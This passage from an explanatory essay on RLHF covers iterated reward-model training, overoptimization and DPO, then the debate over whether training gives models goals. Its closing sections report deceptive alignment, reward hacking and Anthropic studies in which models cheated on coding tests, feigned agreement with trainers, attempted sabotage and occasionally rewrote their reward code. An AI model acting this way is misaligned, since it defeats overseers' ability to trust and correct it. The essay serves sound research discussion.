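so the gain over a single round is b · d · ln k. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round that went as far as d = 7.4 ended with a quality of 0. Two rounds over the same distance give about 2.6, three give 4.1 and four give 5.1. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good in its own neighbourhood as the first one was, and that the distances simply add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail when the rounds became very short. They also noted that new rounds do nothing about the errors that act like random noise.

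By then Anthropic had tried the method on a chat assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to hold conversations with their models and choose between two replies at each turn. About once a week they retrained the reward models and policies on the new choices, then had the workers talk to the new policies. The workers rated the resulting models clearly higher than those trained on a fixed data set. The researchers also ran experiments that held the amount of data constant, to separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data.

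The weekly updates helped most with the highest-scoring answers. An early model seldom gives excellent answers, so a reward model trained on its output has few examples from which to learn the difference between excellent and good. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, such a reward model becomes miscalibrated at the high rewards that the policy is trained to reach.

Bai and colleagues also had a way to detect when a policy had been over-optimized against its reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of them. The two models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other model did. The method takes little extra work and needs no new labels, but it can only find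 errors that the two reward models don't share. Both halves came from the same workers judging the same models, so if a kind of situation is missing from both, the two scores can stay similar even when both are wrong.

### Successive versions of one assistant

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model. Before each round, the developers gathered new preferences on the latest version's answers, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on outputs unlike those it has seen. They said the reward models were meant to learn what people prefer among this assistant's outputs, rather than among any model's outputs. The reward models were therefore meant to be updated along with the assistant, not finished once and used with a different optimizer.

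Meta also recorded how much better the chosen answer was in each comparison, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". It then trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between the scores of two answers when one was much better. This addresses the weakness that lowered the Atari system's score in Seaquest. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, since the two can conflict and one model might not judge both well.

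The developers trained the first four versions using best-of-n. The latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the current reward model picked the best, and the assistant learned to imitate it. The developers added PPO only after the fourth version. Up to the third version, each assistant learned only from answers that the previous version had written. Always replacing old data with new made the assistant lose some of its earlier skills, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. The developers fixed this by bringing back the best answers from all the earlier versions.

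Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) faced the same choice in a controlled study, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a large reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had, and trained a small language model over four rounds. In each round, they collected comparisons of the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimized the policy against it.

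After one round of reward-model training, policies that moved far enough from the start had negative true scores. After four rounds, true scores stayed positive at the same distances, and the gap between predicted and true scores had narrowed. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, as well as using a mixed sample of constant size, gave worse results. Christiano and colleagues had dropped old comparisons in their Atari runs. Keeping all the comparisons makes each round of reward-model training take longer than the last.

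The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the original imitation-trained model. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was new. Correcting the objective is not enough if the policy has already learned bad behavior and its outputs are no longer varied enough for it to discover better behavior.

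Different starting points probably explain why this result differs from the Atari study, in which new policies exploited reward models that had already guided one successful run. Those policies started from scratch, while a restarted language model starts with fluent, sensible answers that the reward model has processed many times, so the answers it produces during training probably stay closer to those.

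The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every design. Gao and colleagues' formula roughly predicts diminishing gains, since the logarithm of k grows more slowly as k increases, but it assumes that each round continues from the last, and the best version here did not. The models were very small by the standards of 2025, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in a reward model. The simulated labeller also left out the effects of fatigue and of being misled by a confident tone. The study supports the case for repeated rounds, but it leaves open how well they work when the judges are wrong.

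Developers also cannot calculate in advance how many labels they need. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect, and it treats accurate laws of this kind as still to be developed. Developers can expect true quality to rise and then fall during a training run, but they have to find the turning point by checking.

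### Training the policy on comparisons directly

The reward model and the reinforcement learning make training complicated. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that avoids both by training the policy directly on the comparisons. It follows in four steps from the formula for the best policy under a penalty.

1. The best policy satisfies π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).
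2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · ln [π(y | x)/ρ(y | x)] + β · ln Z(x).
3. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z(x) is the same, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

> r(A) − r(B) = β · ( ln [π(A)/ρ(A)] − ln [π(B)/ρ(B)] )

4. The noisily rational model of people's choices needs only this difference. It says that a person prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Putting the right-hand side of step 3 in place of the rewards leaves a formula that contains the policy and the starting model but no reward model.

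Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For example, with β = 0.5, the policy might be twice as likely as the starting model to give answer A and half as likely to give B. The bracket in step 3 is then ln 2 + ln 2, or 1.39, so the implied difference in reward is 0.69 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is two thirds. If people choose A more often than that, training raises the probability of A relative to B.

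In the original experiments, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarizing and single-turn dialogue, and was much simpler to run. It lacks the first of the three features because it has no separate reward model for engineers to examine or replace. A reward can still be calculated from the policy's probabilities, which explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, but that reward changes whenever the policy does. DPO keeps the human error model and the penalty unchanged, and combines them in a single formula.

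DPO doesn't require fresh judgements, however. The policy doesn't need to produce answers during training, so developers can train it entirely on comparisons collected earlier, perhaps on a different model's answers. Used this way, DPO merges the objective with the policy, but all the evidence about people is collected before training starts, which was the weakness of the Pong experiment.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization occurs even in methods that have no reward model. The study tested several such methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. As the policy moved away from its starting point, quality followed the same curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting point,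 but it did not prevent overoptimization and might even have made it worse.

The formula suggests one way this can happen, because it depends only on how the two answers in each pair compare. If the policy becomes half as likely to give A, the better answer, and a quarter as likely to give B, the prediction that people prefer A still improves. The lost probability must go to other answers, and the comparisons may contain no information about those.

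### Two meanings of online

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared online and offline methods in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) and found that online methods performed clearly better. They considered whether a fixed data set covers too few kinds of answer or contains answers that are too poor, but neither explanation could account for the gap by itself. Compared with policies trained online, those trained offline became better at telling which of two answers is better but worse at writing answers.

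This fits the formula for DPO, which rewards a policy for ranking pairs of answers correctly but does not evaluate what the policy would write on its own. A policy trained on its own answers gets corrections on the mistakes it actually makes.

This result is easy to misread, though, because the meaning of "online" had changed since 2019. Ziegler and colleagues used it to mean that people kept judging the current policy's outputs. In the later comparison, it means that the policy generates its own answers during training, which a reward model can score without new human judgements. InstructGPT is online in the later sense but mostly offline in the earlier one. The DeepMind study is therefore evidence that a policy should learn from its own behaviour. The evidence on whether the objective should keep changing comes instead from the summarization experiments and the studies of repeated rounds.

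Developers can also collect new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs and train on them with DPO. Wolf and colleagues mention several such schemes, which researchers had studied mostly to see how few labels they need.

Wolf and colleagues wrote in 2025 that industry had widely adopted repeated rounds of RLHF, but the work they cite includes the InstructGPT and Anthropic papers of 2022, which describe different practices. Anthropic updated its reward models about once a week, while OpenAI took most of its comparisons from models that had not yet trained against any reward. Both papers document training in 2022, so they don't show whether a laboratory in 2026 updates its reward models in the middle of a run.

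Even the laboratories that updated their reward models between rounds froze them while a policy trained, as Meta did during PPO. The Atari system did the same, but it went through 500 short rounds, compared with only five for Meta's assistant. A language model that replaces human labellers as the judge is also a frozen reward model if it stays the same throughout training. For mathematics and programming, developers can sometimes avoid a learned reward by checking answers automatically, for example by running tests on the code.

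*RLHF Deciphered* calls the repeated procedure effective but expensive and time-consuming. Each round needs new judgements, a new reward model and more policy training, which is a reason to run fewer rounds. The theorem about training error and the curves of Gao and colleagues both suggest planning a limited budget around how far the policy moves between one set of judgements and the next, because the reward model's score becomes less reliable as that distance grows.

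## The dispute over whether training gives a system an objective, 2019 to 2026

After training, a language model answers users without using the reward model that shaped it, so anything it retains about people's wishes must be in its own network. The two-stage picture assumes that what was learned about those wishes reaches the system that acts on them, because its optimizer maximizes whatever objective the designers supply. A trained network has no obvious place to insert an objective, and since 2019 researchers have disagreed about what objective, if any, training gives it.

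### Red doors and blue doors

Hubinger and colleagues distinguished a base objective from a mesa-objective. The base objective is the score that training uses to pick one network over another. If the chosen network runs a search of its own, the mesa-objective is the standard by which it compares its options. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to do well in training. Once training stops, the base objective no longer affects what the network does.

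In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward no matter how many mazes the agent trains on. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

The household robot could fail like this even with a flawless score. Suppose its reward model subtracts 3 points if the cat is outside, but the family always locks the cat in the kitchen before a practice session. A robot that cares about the cat and a robot that cares only about rooms then earn identical rewards, so the trained robot may not care about the cat even though the score includes it. When the robot chose plan C, by contrast, the score had no term for the cat. Hubinger and colleagues call a score that misses what people intended a failure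 of outer alignment, and a network that pursues something other than the score a failure of inner alignment.

Mindermann and Armstrong had shown that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Conversely, many different goals can earn the same reward in the maze, and more testing doesn't necessarily reveal which one a network has learned. A network might even understand the base objective and pursue it during training only as a means to another goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

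Their argument applies only if the network runs a search, and they wrote that the conditions under which training produces such networks were very poorly understood. They compared training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. They didn't expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny, and used it mainly to show that such a mismatch can happen.

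Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the handover on different grounds on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2020. He said that the classic arguments for AI risk treat making a system capable and giving it a goal as separate processes. On that view, a machine could be highly capable before anyone gave it a goal, and a small mistake in the goal would be disastrous. In machine learning, the same training usually shapes both. If a cleaning robot wrecked the house while tidying it, it would be failing at its task, and its makers would probably notice long before it became highly capable.

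This makes the crudest version of the story, in which a superhuman system pursues a score that nobody checked, less likely. It is less reassuring about the blue doors, where the agent's skill and goal do come from the same training and the goal is still wrong. One reply to Garfinkel was that he had shown the older arguments to be overextended but had not shown them to be false, which matters because newer arguments still use some of them as premises.

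### What a reward does to a network

Hubinger and colleagues treated the reward as a goal that training might fail to pass on. Alex Turner, who had written his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it is a mistake to think of reward as a goal in the first place. His argument concerns a family of algorithms that includes PPO. The simplest member of the family, REINFORCE, changes the network after each action like this:

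> change in θ = α · R · ∇ ln π(a | s)

θ stands for the network's internal numbers, α is a step size, and R is the reward that followed. The last term is the direction in which to move θ to make action a more likely in situation s. The reward sets how far to move.

Suppose the robot picks up a sock with probability 1/(1 + e^−w), where the number w starts at 0, so the probability starts at 0.5. If the robot picks up the sock and the reward is 1, then with α = 1, w rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 to 0.5, and the probability rises to 0.62. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 0.73. The update strengthens whatever led the robot to pick up the sock, but nothing in it writes "get reward" into the network.

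Turner therefore proposed calling reward a "cognition-updater". For example, a person might press a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in the bin, which teaches the robot to notice rubbish and grab it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a habit of seeking button presses. A robot that wants the rubbish in the bin may even avoid the button, since pressing it would make the robot want something else.

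One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should select for agents that want reward. Turner answered that it selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only for reaching the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red things equally. In his view, the textbook theorems that guarantee convergence on the highest-reward policy don't support the objection either, because a real agent can't try everything; a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

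He concluded that researchers should stop looking for outer objectives that are safe to maximize and instead use rewards to build good habits of thought. But he said the argument doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximizes reward explicitly, and that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. He later acknowledged that this case weakens one of his 2022 arguments, that a system would learn other goals before it knew anything about reward. A language model has been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about getting reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

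Part of the disagreement is about words. Critics of the essay pointed out that the training algorithm does search for a policy with high reward. That is compatible with the policy pursuing a different goal. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes goals as success metrics from goals as target states. After training ends, a system may still pursue target states, but it is no longer being optimized for a success metric. People keep learning, so both processes run at once in them. A robot that kept learning from the family after deployment would be closer to the human case, and the reward would keep reshaping its goals.

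A more serious objection is that Turner's claim covers a narrow and outdated kind of agent, and that today's language models cheat on tests because they optimize reward. Turner answers that a model that hard-codes a program's expected outputs has found an unintended solution to its task, which is not the same as seeking the reward signal for its own sake. By his definition, a reward optimizer must reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

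### Tidying the room or pleasing the grader

Turner had already objected to the two-stage picture in 2021, when he said on the AXRP podcast that objective maximization was an unnatural frame for producing the properties people want from a very capable AI. Under that frame, the system considers every outcome it could bring about and applies a rule to find the best one.

In essays published late in 2022, he extended this to agents built to satisfy a grader, meaning any component that scores plans. He compared a child who values working hard with one who values plans that his mental model of his mother would rate highly. The two may behave identically for years, but only the second has a reason to look for a plan that fools the model. Similarly, a robot that cares about a tidy house would see a loophole in its learned score as a mistake to avoid, while one that cares about the score would want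 to exploit it. Making the second robot smarter would also make it better at finding loopholes. On this view, the design itself causes overoptimization, and improving the grader only delays it.

But nobody knows how to produce the first child on purpose. Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop these ideas, suggested on AXRP in 2023 that an AI should form its values, as far as possible, by the same process that forms human ones. He argued that this makes sense when people are unsure what their values are and how to quantify them. The approach avoids having to write the values down, but it requires understanding how people acquire them. The same process also produces cruel people, so copying it would not be enough without knowing which circumstances matter.

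### Values that don't fit on one scale

This dispute leaves open whether it makes sense to give a system a utility function at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that even worries about inner alignment are usually framed as a mismatch between the utility function a system learned and the one people intended, and it questions whether people have a utility function for the system to learn.

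A person may be unable to decide between a year abroad and a year looking after a parent. If the two options had exactly equal utility, an extra £100 for the year abroad would settle the choice. Often it doesn't, because the person has no common scale for the two. The paper mentions one alternative, which is to give each option a range of values. If the year abroad is worth between 3 and 7 and the year at home between 4 and 6, neither ranks above the other, and that remains true if the first range rises by 0.5. A system that used ranges could report that it had no ranking, whereas a maximizer would pick an option based on a meaningless difference.

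Rewards for single moments also can't capture preferences about how events fit together over time. A robot told to water the plants once a week can't be scored on the present moment alone unless its description of that moment includes a record of the past. A deeper objection is that people construct their preferences by deliberating about reasons and values, so preferences shouldn't be the starting point. The paper accepts learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade everything off on one scale. For a general assistant, it recommends standards that suit the role and that the people affected have agreed on.

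It also rejects the old claim that a rational agent must maximize expected utility, and suggests building tools whose preferences are coherent only locally. That would remove the third feature of the two-stage picture as well as the learned function. But the network still has to acquire a standard for good assistants. If labellers judge whether each answer meets the standard and training rewards the ones that do, the blue-door problem returns, even though the target is better chosen.

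### Pointing the search somewhere else

John Wentworth proposed to make the handover by direct intervention. His 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* starts from two assumptions about a trained network. The first is that it contains a concept that would make a good target, such as human values or what the user intends. (This follows from a hypothesis that different minds learning about the same world arrive at much the same concepts.) The second is that it contains a general-purpose search that can work towards many different goals. Given tools good enough to read a network's internals, engineers would then do three things:

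1. Find the concept.
2. Find the search.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at the concept.

This rebuilds the two-stage picture inside the network, with the concept as the learned objective and the search as the optimizer. It would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because engineers would set the target themselves. Wentworth acknowledged that they would probably have to compose the target in the network's own conceptual language and repeat the rewiring during training, while the search was still forming. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

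Rohin Shah doubted the second assumption. In the discussion beneath *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he argued that search takes a lot of computation. A network limited to 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten or a million, in which case most of the intelligence lies in whatever proposed those plans. Redirecting the final comparison would not change which plans are proposed. If the household robot only generates plans for tidying, it won't feed the cat even when asked to pick the plan that is best for the cat.

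Wentworth replied that good shortcuts often don't depend on the goal. For example, someone lost in a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide, wherever the exit is. He also cited a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. The colleague had evidently used the same mind for all of these tasks.

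But Shah asked what would happen to the part of that colleague that chose what to work on next. Wentworth answered that engineers should set only the outermost goal and let the network choose its own subgoals. Shah agreed that a network could be built this way and saw no strong reason the method would fail on it. He still expected real systems to depend more heavily on the domains they were trained in.

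Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose shortcuts and endgame tables exist to win games. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, it would lose most of its strength. A system redirected to human values could likewise fall behind rivals that kept the goals they had trained for. How much this matters depends on how hard those rivals compete, which can't be determined with interpretability tools.

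### What GPT-4 knew

Wentworth's first assumption, at least, looked more plausible once language models could discuss ethics. In his 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett asked whether this ability resolved an older worry about AI. He distinguished two problems, specifying a function that scores outcomes as people would and getting an AI to care about that function. He argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected both to be hard.

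Barnett's evidence includes a 2017 talk by the institute's Nate Soares, a very direct statement of the two-stage picture. Soares thought most of the critical work lay in designing a good value learner and properly connecting its result to a "sorta-argmax process", roughly a maximizer. Barnett thought GPT-4 had gone a long way towards supplying the value function, because it usually gave a reasonable answer when asked whether an outcome was good or bad, and people could read the answer. He expected developers would soon be able to use such a model as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgement.

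Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected superintelligences to have trouble modelling reality accurately, and that the hard part was making them care. The institute's research agenda had compared this to people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for and still use contraceptives. Soares added that around 2021 he had predicted that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions, so their success was little evidence of anything. Another participant answered that GPT-3 had come out in 2020, so by 2021 Soares might already have changed his mind in the way Barnett was asking for.

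Barnett had agreed from the start that knowing differs from caring, and said he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared. He went further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he called it conceivable that GPT-4's good conduct was fake but thought it more plausible that alignment generalizes well, as many other properties of trained models do. He granted that this didn't immediately make smarter-than-human systems easy to align.

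In some of the exchange, the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the judgements people give when asked. Several of his opponents meant something closer to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which is what people would conclude if they knew and understood far more. Asking GPT-4 produces the judgements Barnett had in mind, but it does not obviously produce extrapolated volition.

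Barnett is right that something changed. A language model would rate plan C as bad without having watched the household, because its training data includes text about cats. No inverse reinforcement learning method from the 2000s could have done this. But he also defines the goal as a function that can be optimized safely, and his evidence concerns ordinary questions. A model can correctly judge nearly every outcome people describe to it and still misjudge the one that a strong optimizer finds.

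Lawrence Chan recalls that by 2022 some people planned to ask a model trained on the internet to predict what people want, then fine-tune a model to maximize the predicted reward. He considers this closely related to the naive strategy of his student days. The plan replaces inverse reinforcement learning with prediction but keeps the two stages and the assumption that the fine-tuned model will adopt the predicted reward as its objective.

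### Going beyond what people can do

Joar Skalse's case for explicit rewards, in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), is unaffected by much of this criticism because it is about what designers must supply. He grants that imitation or prompting can produce results similar to those of the reward stage of language-model training. Engineers can also steer some models by adjusting their internal activity directly. But all these methods draw on what people already know how to do, so he expects superhuman systems to need a reward, as with his chess program.

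He also distinguishes the reinforcement learning problem from the algorithms of the same name, and says his research concerns the problem. Turner's account of what the algorithms do to a network therefore doesn't refute him. A system could reach superhuman results because a reward trained its habits, or because it searches for high-reward plans whenever it acts, as AssistanceZero did in Minecraft.

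If the reward only trains habits, it has to be accurate for the behaviour that comes up in training, and the habits have to carry over to new situations. But if a search uses the reward to choose every move, the reward has to be accurate for everything the search can reach. Skalse's argument is strongest for the second kind of system, which still uses something close to the original two-stage design.

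### Models that learned to cheat

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) provides some of the best evidence on what reward training instils. Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to do other things the coding rewards had not been designed to encourage: it cooperated with malicious users, feigned agreement with its trainers' aims, and attempted sabotage when it worked as a coding agent.

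In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple handover. Both versions of the tasks rewarded the same tricks, yet the resulting models behaved differently elsewhere. What a model learns from a reward seems to depend partly on how it interprets the rewarded act, which fits Turner's emphasis on the thoughts that a reward strengthens. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. The correction held in the kinds of situations the training data covered, which resembles the maze case.

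The experiment doesn't establish that the model had a single goal, or that it maximized anything. The researchers chose tasks they knew to be exploitable and gave the model knowledge of how to exploit them, so the results show what can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

An earlier Anthropic experiment, from 2024, bears more directly on whether models have reward itself as their objective. Researchers trained models on a series of increasingly serious ways to game a task, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. The models rewrote that code in well under 1% of trials. Turner takes this as support for his view. The result is evidence against a strong drive to tamper, at least in those models, but a model could have reward as its objective and still leave the code alone, for instance because it had learned that such edits are forbidden.

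Agents' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training data. Turner has proposed a sharper test, in which a system must choose between leaving a task undone for a higher reward and finishing it for no extra reward. He predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce a system that both chooses the reward in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal itself, unless someone has trained or told it to.
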